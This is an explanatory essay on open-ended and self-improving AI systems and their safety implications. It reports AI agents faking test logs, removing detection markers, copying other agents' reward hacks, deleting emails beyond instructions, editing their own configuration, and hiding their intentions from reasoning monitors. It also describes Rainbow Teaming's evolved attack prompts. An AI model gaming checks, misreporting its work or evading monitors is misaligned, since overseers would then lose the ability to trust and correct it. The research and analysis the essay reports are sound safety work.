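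Another problem is that imperfect evaluation functions can reward worse programs. On programming-contest tasks, two of the four systems often improved their visible scores while doing worse on hidden tests. ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 rating points on one hidden test even though its visible score rose. The mathematical problems mostly avoid this because a computer can check directly whether the spheres overlap.

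### Setting and solving puzzles

AlphaEvolve's users still choose the problem. In the system described in *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model invents programming puzzles and then solves them. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. If the program fails to run, breaks safety rules or gives inconsistent outputs, the system rejects it. The remaining programs become three kinds of puzzle:

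- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given examples of inputs and outputs, write the program.

The solver earns reward for correct answers. If it solves a puzzle in a share p of its attempts, the setter earns 1 − p, or nothing if p is 0. A puzzle that the solver gets right once in eight attempts therefore earns the setter ⅞. This reward equals exact regret, except that puzzles the solver never solves earn nothing, so it favours the hardest puzzles that the solver sometimes gets right.

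Running the code supplies the answer, so the model can't reward itself for a mistake. A 7-billion-parameter coding model gained about 10 points on average across programming and mathematics tests. However, the puzzles must be about programs, and a person still chose the three types of puzzle.

R-Zero, another system from 2025, has no computer check on the answers. One copy of a language model, the setter, writes mathematics questions, and another, the solver, tries to answer them. The new questions have no known answers, so the solver answers each one several times and the system treats the most common answer as correct. The setter's reward is 1 − 2|q − ½|, where q is the share of answers that match the most common one, so the reward is highest when half of them match. This reward is closer to the learnability score of Rutherford and colleagues than to regret.

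R-Zero improved a 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics scores by about 6 points over three rounds. But as the questions became harder, the share of the solver's training answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. The setter can also earn a high reward for an ambiguous question if it splits the solver's answers evenly.

Competitive games avoid both problems, because their rules determine who won. In SPIRAL, also from 2025, a language model plays against itself in simple games, including tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and three-card Kuhn poker. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests by almost 9 points, even though the game contains hardly any mathematics.

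### Was the ability already in the base model?

The SPIRAL result is surprising because a three-card game is far too small to contain the methods needed for competition mathematics. The model had already seen a great deal of mathematics in its original training, so it probably learned from the game to reason carefully and use what it knew.

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University studied the same question for ordinary reinforcement learning in 2025. They compared trained models with the base models they came from, and gave each many attempts at every problem. If a model solves a problem in a share p of attempts, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

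1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Training raises its success rate on the first to 50% but lowers it on the second to 0. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 25% on average and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model has an over 99% chance of solving each one, while the trained model still can't solve the second.

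Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models. Trained models were more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but the base models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts. They concluded that training had mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

Researchers at Nvidia replied that such training had been too short and too narrow. When they trained a small model for longer on more varied tasks, it solved some kinds of puzzle that its base model failed on every attempt. Many attempts also give a base model more chances to guess a short answer correctly with bad reasoning. A model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right.

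Gideoni and colleagues cite evidence that some models reason better after training even when their rewards are random, which is another reason to be careful with small gains. Without a comparison against random rewards, a higher score after self-play is weak evidence that the self-made problems taught the model anything.

The argument is weaker for discovery than it seems. If a computer can check every answer reliably, developers can sample thousands of attempts, so an ability that the base model shows only rarely may be enough. Independent sampling succeeded in Gideoni and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that this is often true of the problems AlphaEvolve works on. It is still unclear whether self-play can keep adding abilities that the base model lacks, since most of the experiments used small models and short training.

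### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for nearly all real software. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* presents a system that tests its changes instead. The Japanese company developed it with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia.

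The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the program that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, which edits its own program to create a new agent. If the new agent still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, and its score on programming tasks affects how often the system picks it in later rounds. Weaker agents stay in the archive too, because their descendants may perform better.

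On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with automatic tests, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 31%. Versions without the archive or without self-modification did worse. The agents had given themselves better file-editing tools and learned to compare several attempted solutions.

These gains have a limit, because the agents changed the program around the language model but not the model itself. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) adds that the agents could not change the outer process that maintains the archive and chooses parents.

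The developers also found that agents sometimes tampered with the evidence of their success. One agent was supposed to test its code but instead wrote a false log saying that the tests had passed. Since the log became part of its context, the agent later treated the false results as real. The developers then asked the system to reduce such false reports, which they detected using markers in the agent's output. One agent removed the markers, against its instructions, and so got a perfect score without solving the problem.

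This kind of specification gaming was impossible for AlphaZero, because no move in chess changes the rules that decide who won. The second agent, however, could edit the code that produced the evidence about it. The developers caught both cases by reading the agents' outputs and the recorded changes to their code.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys later systems that extend the idea in several ways. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its descendants' scores as well as its own. For example, an agent that scores 40% and whose descendants average 42% may be a worse parent than one that scores 35% and whose descendants average 50%. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

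Other systems, including Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls these systems "fully open-ended", which seems too strong. Making the procedure editable removes one limit, but an agent still depends on a language model that people trained and on tests that people chose.

### The discoveries of 2026 as a test

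In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which every item gets one of k colours, and each rule links two items so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If a colouring can satisfy every rule, you can find it easily by trying each colour for one item and following the rules to the rest.

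The puzzle becomes much harder if a few rules have to fail. The conjecture states that for any small ε and δ, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where at least a share 1 − ε of the rules can hold from those where at most a share δ can. NP-hard means that a fast method for this task would also solve a huge class of problems that have no known fast method. The conjecture implies that, for many practical problems, no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations unless every problem in that class has a fast method.

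AlphaEvolve had already contributed to this field on a smaller scale. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that other researchers used it to prove new limits on approximating the travelling salesman problem and MAX-k-CUT, the problem of dividing a network into k groups with as many links as possible between them. AlphaEvolve's role there is fairly clear, because it searches for a particular object that a computer can score. A conjecture about all puzzles of a certain kind needs a general argument, and there is usually no way to score a partly correct proof.

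The Unique Games proof strongly supports one part of the 2024 prediction, that systems built on language models can discover important things that no human knows. It gives much less support to the claim that open-ended methods are the way to make such discoveries. A proof checker can establish that an argument is correct, but not how the model became able to find it. Scale, reinforcement learning on problems written by people, a long search and self-made training problems could all have contributed. Separating their effects would require training similar models with and without each one.

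If people wrote the model's training problems, the model was like an agent trained on a very large hand-made curriculum. People also posed the Unique Games Conjecture, and had considered it important for over twenty years. Proving the conjecture requires extraordinary ability, but an open-ended system would also have to find the next question worth asking.

In a 2026 talk described in Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), Roberta Raileanu of Google DeepMind said that AI research agents improve quickly on open problems at first and then stall, while human experts given more time keep improving. She thought the agents were good at varying and combining known methods but poor at conceptual leaps. Some of her evidence may predate the October proof, which weakens her claim about conceptual leaps more than her claim about known methods. Her main point was that researchers have good search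 methods but no reliable way to reward an idea for being new and promising.

### Google DeepMind's team and the companies that left it

Raileanu, who co-wrote the XLand paper, has led Google DeepMind's open-endedness team since October 2025, according to her CV (2026). Tim Rocktäschel, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has left to co-found Recursive Superintelligence (Tech.eu, *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise*, 2026). GV, an investor in the company, also names Clune as a co-founder in its announcement, *Recursive Superintelligence*.

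Recursive aims to build AI that improves itself through "an open-ended process of automated scientific discovery", according to its joint announcement with Amazon, *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026). Its system proposes ideas, runs experiments and uses the results to choose the next experiment. By July 2026 the company was worth $4.65 billion, and its system had set records on three benchmarks, including one for training a small language model as quickly as possible. These benchmarks have clear scores, so working on them is more like solving AlphaEvolve's problems than searching for new questions.

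In October Recursive released its first model, Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, reports that the research system worked on nearly every part of Flint, from the training data to the code that runs it. A small team of people and agents finished it in under four months. Flint is a product of automated research, but to demonstrate recursive self-improvement, Recursive would have to show that each model makes the system better at building the next one.

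Other DeepMind researchers have returned to the older idea of learning from games. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, now runs Ineffable Intelligence, which hopes to reach superintelligence with similar methods. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company is worth $5 billion and that Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on AlphaStar and XLand, has joined as a co-founder.

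At Google DeepMind, Raileanu's team is extending XLand's approach to AI research. Its DiscoBench program can generate more than 400 million research tasks, such as finding a better training method for an image classifier. As with AdA's tasks, this number overstates the variety, because the tasks combine a limited set of research areas and components. In early results, agents that trained on more varied tasks did better on tasks they had not seen.

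## What self-generated capability growth means for safety

Agents that train on DiscoBench practise AI research, so if the training works, they get better at building their own successors. Researchers began to worry about such systems well before any existed. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether anyone can control a search that is valuable because it surprises its designers. They offered few confident recommendations because hardly anyone had studied the problem. Clune and Lehman had helped to create POET and wanted open-endedness to succeed.

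### How the designer's aim can get lost

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three things that can come apart:

- The **ideal objective** is what the designer wants, including that nobody comes to harm.
- The **explicit incentives** are what the algorithm actually rewards.
- The **agent incentives** are the goals that the resulting agents pursue.

A designer who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy. The reward in an open-ended search is less direct, because it reflects the designer's guess about which conditions will eventually produce something useful. For example, the XLand team wanted a generally capable agent, but it rewarded its agents for things like standing near a sphere. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy.

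Agents can also learn goals that differ from the reward. Hunger helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

A curriculum that selects tasks by regret can correct some of these errors. Suppose a generator has so far put every sphere upstairs, and the agent has learned to climb instead of looking for spheres. When the generator puts a sphere downstairs, the agent fails, its regret rises, and the curriculum gives it more tasks of that kind. But if the generator can only put spheres upstairs, climbing always earns full reward and regret stays at zero. People would discover the mistake only after moving the agent to a different environment.

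Evolution also offers grounds for a more hopeful view. Humans do not simply try to have as many children as possible, and Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth, including justice and creativity, comes from this departure from evolution's incentives. They suggest that if there are objective moral truths, other intelligent agents might also reason their way to them. By contrast, the orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of any intelligence could pursue almost any goal, even one as trivial as making paperclips.

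The evolutionary example is weak evidence for the hopeful view because it is a single case, and the people who judge its outcome to be good are products of evolution.

Attempts to steer living things have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and left the pest unaffected. The breeders inspected every generation and chose the parents, while nobody could take the toads back. This difference suggests that an open-ended search is easier to control if people can examine its products before they spread.

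Ecoffet and colleagues proposed experiments that need few resources. One would copy a search partway through, continue the copies with different random numbers and measure how far their results diverge. Another would use novelty search to find as many new behaviours as possible for a simulated robot without ever trying one that crashes it into a wall.

### Safety tests that go out of date

A developer can test a finished model before releasing it, but an open-ended system keeps changing after the test. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, define the estimated risk of an artifact A at time t as

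Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ],

where h(A) is the harm it does and Mₜ is the observer's current model of the system. An artifact is acceptably safe if this risk is at most some threshold ε. A safety certificate fails if an earlier artifact meets the threshold but a later one does not.

For example, suppose ε is 0.05 and a system designs industrial chemicals. This year's designs have an estimated risk of 0.01, so the system passes. If next year's designs have an estimated risk of 0.2, this year's approval should not cover them.

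The formula uses the observer's knowledge at time t for both artifacts, so it describes only dangers the observer already expects. It leaves out the worst case, in which the observer also gives next year's design a risk of 0.01 and learns that the true risk is 0.2 only once the design exists. Sheth and colleagues clearly have such surprises in mind, since they stress how hard it is to foresee which discoveries will be dangerous.

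A system can be unpredictable without being harmful. For example, a counter that follows coin tosses becomes increasingly hard to predict but cannot hurt anyone. Sheth and colleagues accept that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a loss of alignment. But novelty limits how much a test can reassure us, because the tested artifacts become less and less typical of what the system produces.

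Their examples come from simpler agents. One OpenClaw agent, working through a real email inbox, ran short of working memory, lost an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting messages. This memory failure had little to do with open-endedness. In a case closer to the concern, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks that its behaviour had changed.

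Sheth and colleagues want developers to address the risks of open-ended systems before developing them further. Hughes and colleagues argue that the solutions may depend on how a system works, so safety and open-endedness research have to proceed together. The second view seems right for simulated robots, because they can do little harm and there is little to study until someone builds the system. This approach works for systems that improve a company's own models only if the company is willing to slow down when safety research falls behind.

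### When competition rewards exploitation

Competition makes agents good at finding weaknesses in one another, which is harmless in StarCraft. It could be harmful if the other side consists of people, or if everyone would do better by cooperating. Suppose a population of agents learns to negotiate, and each agent's score depends on whether it and its partner are honest:

| | Honest partner | Deceptive partner |
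|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 5 | 1 |
| Deceptive agent | 7 | 2 |

A deceptive agent scores more whether or not its partner is deceptive. Population-based training that copies the higher scorers would therefore spread deception until every agent scores 2 instead of 5. This would happen even though nobody rewarded deception itself and the program worked as intended at every step, replacing weaker agents with stronger ones.

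Sheth and colleagues warn more generally that agents with harmless individual incentives can settle into a harmful equilibrium. Tierra, a 1991 simulation in which self-copying programs evolved, is a mild example. It produced parasites and then parasites of those parasites.

Exploitation is not inevitable. In Capture the Flag, competition between teams taught agents to work with their teammates, and human players rated them as good partners. What agents learn depends on what their scores reward, so designers can influence it, at least while they still write the rules of the game. They have less influence when separately built systems interact. Hughes and colleagues mention flash crashes, in which feedback loops cause sudden falls in financial markets, and suggest that two open-ended systems might even stop each other from making progress.

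### Does following a system mean overseeing it?

Hughes and colleagues want open-ended systems to stay learnable for people, partly so that people can oversee them. But the definition of learnability is too weak for it to count as a form of oversight.

Learnability requires the observer's expected loss to fall as it sees more artifacts, but sets no limit on how large the loss can remain. Suppose the loss is

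E[ℓ(t, T)] = 1,000 + (T − t).

The loss rises with T and falls with t, so the system is both novel and learnable. But the loss on the next artifact is 1,001 whether the observer has seen one artifact or a million, so the observer never gets better at predicting what the system will do next.

The condition also uses an average, which can hide rare disasters. If one artifact in 10,000 is dangerous and adds 100 points to the observer's loss, the expected loss rises by only 0.01.

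Someone who can predict a system's next artifact may still not know its effects. For example, a chemist who has studied a system's earlier drugs might correctly predict the structure of the next one without knowing whether it damages the liver. If the system acts on its discoveries immediately, people may not understand a discovery until after it has done harm.

In Go, for example, professionals learned a great deal from superhuman programs and improved their play, but nobody found that amateurs could beat KataGo with a ring of stones until a program was trained to attack it. Because people were learning from what these programs did well, they had little reason to look for weaknesses.

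In some fields, people can check a result that they cannot follow. A proof checker can confirm a proof of any length, even if no mathematician understands it. Such a check covers only what it was designed to test. It can show that a theorem is true, but it cannot show whether publishing the theorem would break a widely used encryption method.

A system no longer counts as "open-ended" once its observers can't learn to predict it, but it keeps its abilities. Developers could still use the definition as an alarm by regularly asking experts to predict what a system will do next, and pausing it when seeing more of its history stops improving their predictions. This would detect a loss of understanding, but not a danger that experts had overlooked all along.

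Besides learnability, Hughes and colleagues want systems that explain themselves or aim to teach people, and that draw attention to unexpected and possibly important results. They also think some safety problems will be impossible to foresee, so the combined system of people and AI has to learn from each failure and become stronger. That is sensible for failures people can recover from. But explaining, teaching and drawing attention to results all depend on the system to choose what people need to know, which a system with the wrong goals might do badly.

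### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that build on one another's work can pass on bad solutions as well as good ones. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with six commercial models. ("Reward hacking" is another name for specification gaming.) The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each model session once per round.

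Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. Under the instructions, agents could not write code to fit particular tests and had to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass by breaking these rules. In the team experiments, agents could read a file containing their teammates' earlier code and, usually, whether the system had accepted each submission.

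These are results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that accounted for about 80% of the agents:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted work | 33% |
| After seeing only honest work | 4% |
| After seeing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid traced the difference between 7% and 33% to one sentence in the team instructions, not to teamwork itself. The sentence told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone read it, 30 of 68 cheated. Acceptance also affected cheating in other experiments. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

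A warning from an honest teammate helped much more if it came before the system accepted the cheat. With a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one labelled as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' unlabelled code. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest code. Among the rest, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those without one.

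The 94% rate probably overstates how readily agents would copy cheats in ordinary work. Honest code could never pass, so a teammate's cheat was the only working example. In most experiments, Vaid also planted the first cheat. Models also varied a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### From deployment to training

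All the models in Vaid's experiments had fixed weights, so the results are about deployment. The agents were responding to text in their context and did not learn a lasting habit. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

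The effect could become permanent if developers train models on accepted work. Vaid leaves open whether this happens, but cites other studies in which models that learned to cheat on some tasks during training also cheated on unrelated ones.

Some self-improving systems, such as AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, could have the same problem without any training. Both build on an archive of earlier programs. If a program cheats the evaluator, its high score makes it more likely to be used as an example or a parent. The archive then has the same role as the shared record in Vaid's experiments.

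The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case at Google DeepMind, in which a group of agents was supposed to prove mathematical statements. One agent found a way to get false proofs accepted, and the platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Other agents looking there for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

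It is hard to tell from such incidents how much agents influence one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents shared exploits on a message board, and points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem by deciding what each agent would see, which makes the experiments better evidence of influence even though the tasks were artificial.

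### Does growth stop before it becomes dangerous?

A common reply to these concerns is that self-generated growth has always reached a limit. AdA's new abilities apparently levelled off after about a month, OpenAI did not expect its hide-and-seek agents to develop more than six strategies, and AlphaEvolve depends on evaluation functions that people write. The task space, computing power and evaluator can each limit a system.

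The task space gives the strongest guarantee about what an agent can learn. An XLand agent cannot learn to break into computers, because XLand has no computers. Language-model agents lose this protection when they can write arbitrary code or use the Internet.

Computing power limits progress, and developers can control it because they can end a training run at any time. But more efficient algorithms allow more progress with the same computing power, and finding such algorithms is one purpose of these systems. An evaluator directs a search only towards what it measures, which protects people only if high scores are hard to fake. They are not always hard to fake, as Sakana AI's agent showed when it removed the markers used to detect its false reports.

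Growth may also level off only after a system has become dangerous. Suppose a system gains 10 points of ability in its first round of self-improvement, 5 in the second, 2.5 in the third and so on. It can never gain more than 20 points, but if it becomes dangerous after gaining 16, it will reach that point in the third round. AlphaZero's progress in chess also slowed eventually, at a level far above any human player. The plateaus are good evidence that this kind of growth need not accelerate without end, but they do not show that it stops at a safe level.

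### Using the same methods to find flaws

Competition and evolution can also help developers find problems before release. AlphaStar's exploiters found weaknesses in its StarCraft agents, and nine rounds of attack and defence made KataGo harder to beat, though new attacks still succeeded.

Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method that Raileanu and Rocktäschel helped develop, evolves prompts that attack language models. It fills a grid in which each row is a type of harm and each column is a style of attack. One language model rewrites an existing prompt to suit another square, and a second model judges whether the new prompt works better than the one already there. Developers can then train the target model to refuse the prompts in the grid. The grid makes the attacks varied, which KataGo's defenders struggled to achieve. But people choose the rows and columns, so the grid omits any kind of harm they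 didn't list.

Debate uses self-play for oversight. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, a person picks the winner, and training rewards it. This is meant to give each copy an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Hughes and colleagues cite debate as a design that might help people understand and control a system.

Suppose the debaters disagree about the sum of 1,000 numbers, which the judge has no time to add up. Each debater gives a subtotal for each half of the list. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, and the judge asks them to split that half again. After at most ten splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge can settle the dispute by looking it up.

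Most important questions do not divide so neatly. If a debater can win by being persuasive, self-play will make it more persuasive, whether or not its answers are right. Two copies of the same model may also miss the same mistake.

Training against a detector can backfire in a similar way. Vaid describes an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which a monitor detected cheating by reading models' written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, evading the monitor became a new challenge for the models, and strongly optimised ones went on cheating but stopped revealing their intentions. Developers therefore have good reason to keep some tests out of training, even if training on them would remove more of the known faults.

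### What Google DeepMind's safety framework requires

All these methods assume that someone looks for a dangerous ability in time. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that if AI takes over much of AI development, governments may not recognise new threats, such as weapons or cyberattacks, until it is too late to prepare. Experts disagree about how likely such rapid progress is. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, notes that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

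Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets three thresholds that are relevant here. The security levels refer to a scale for protecting a model's weights from theft, developed by the research organisation RAND:

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth and situational awareness | It understands its situation and can evade basic oversight so well that, without extra safeguards, it might significantly undermine human control | Whatever the company considers adequate |
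| Acceleration of AI research | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Level 3 |
| Automation of AI research | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | Level 4 |

A model that reaches either of the research thresholds needs a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Safeguards can include monitoring, limits on what the model can do and further alignment training. The company must approve these safeguards before releasing the model or putting it to high-risk internal use, but the framework does not require them for further development.

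This exception matters for self-generated growth because an autocurriculum works during development. An agent that practises on tasks it sets itself could gain abilities without the safeguards it would need for release. If the agent also edits Google's training code, that might count as high-risk internal use. The security requirements do apply during development, but they mainly protect against theft and tampering.

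Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold covers gradual growth in principle, since it depends on the overall pace of progress. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised Anthropic's risk report for missing the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it. Google DeepMind avoids that gap by having a separate threshold for acceleration.

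But the threshold is vague about what counts as "historical". Suppose AI progress becomes 5% faster every quarter. After 15 quarters it is about twice as fast as at the start, which would presumably cross the threshold. If the company instead compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, the increase is always about 22%. The threshold also describes acceleration that has already happened, so crossing it gives no advance warning of the change.

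The framework's "alert thresholds" are meant to give earlier notice by flagging a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Faster growth makes this harder. Suppose an alert goes off when a model is halfway to a critical level and the next assessment is six months away. If the model's ability doubles every six months, the assessment comes just in time. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to three months, the model crosses the level three months before the assessment. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or change the alerts if progress speeds up, but does not commit to a schedule.

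For examples of safeguards, the framework refers to the company's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, whose lead author is Rohin Shah. That paper assumes that capabilities will not make large jumps relative to the computing power and research effort behind them, so developers can try safeguards on weaker systems first. It also accepts that AI-driven research could compress this growth into a short time. Gradual growth fits the assumption, although new behaviour can still appear quite suddenly. In hide-and-seek, seekers began to surf on boxes after about 280 million games without a new strategy.

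As of October 2026, Google DeepMind does not think its models have reached the research thresholds. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, but does find that AI is automating some parts of the work with people still involved. FutureSearch (2026) reports that the model's documentation lists both the acceleration and automation thresholds as not reached. It estimates an about 31% chance that the company will report crossing one of its earlier alert thresholds for AI research before the end of 2027.

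Google DeepMind itself decides what counts as a substantial acceleration, measures whether it has occurred and determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the AI risk newsletter frontierrisk, describes the 2026 version as an improvement but criticises its limited external accountability.
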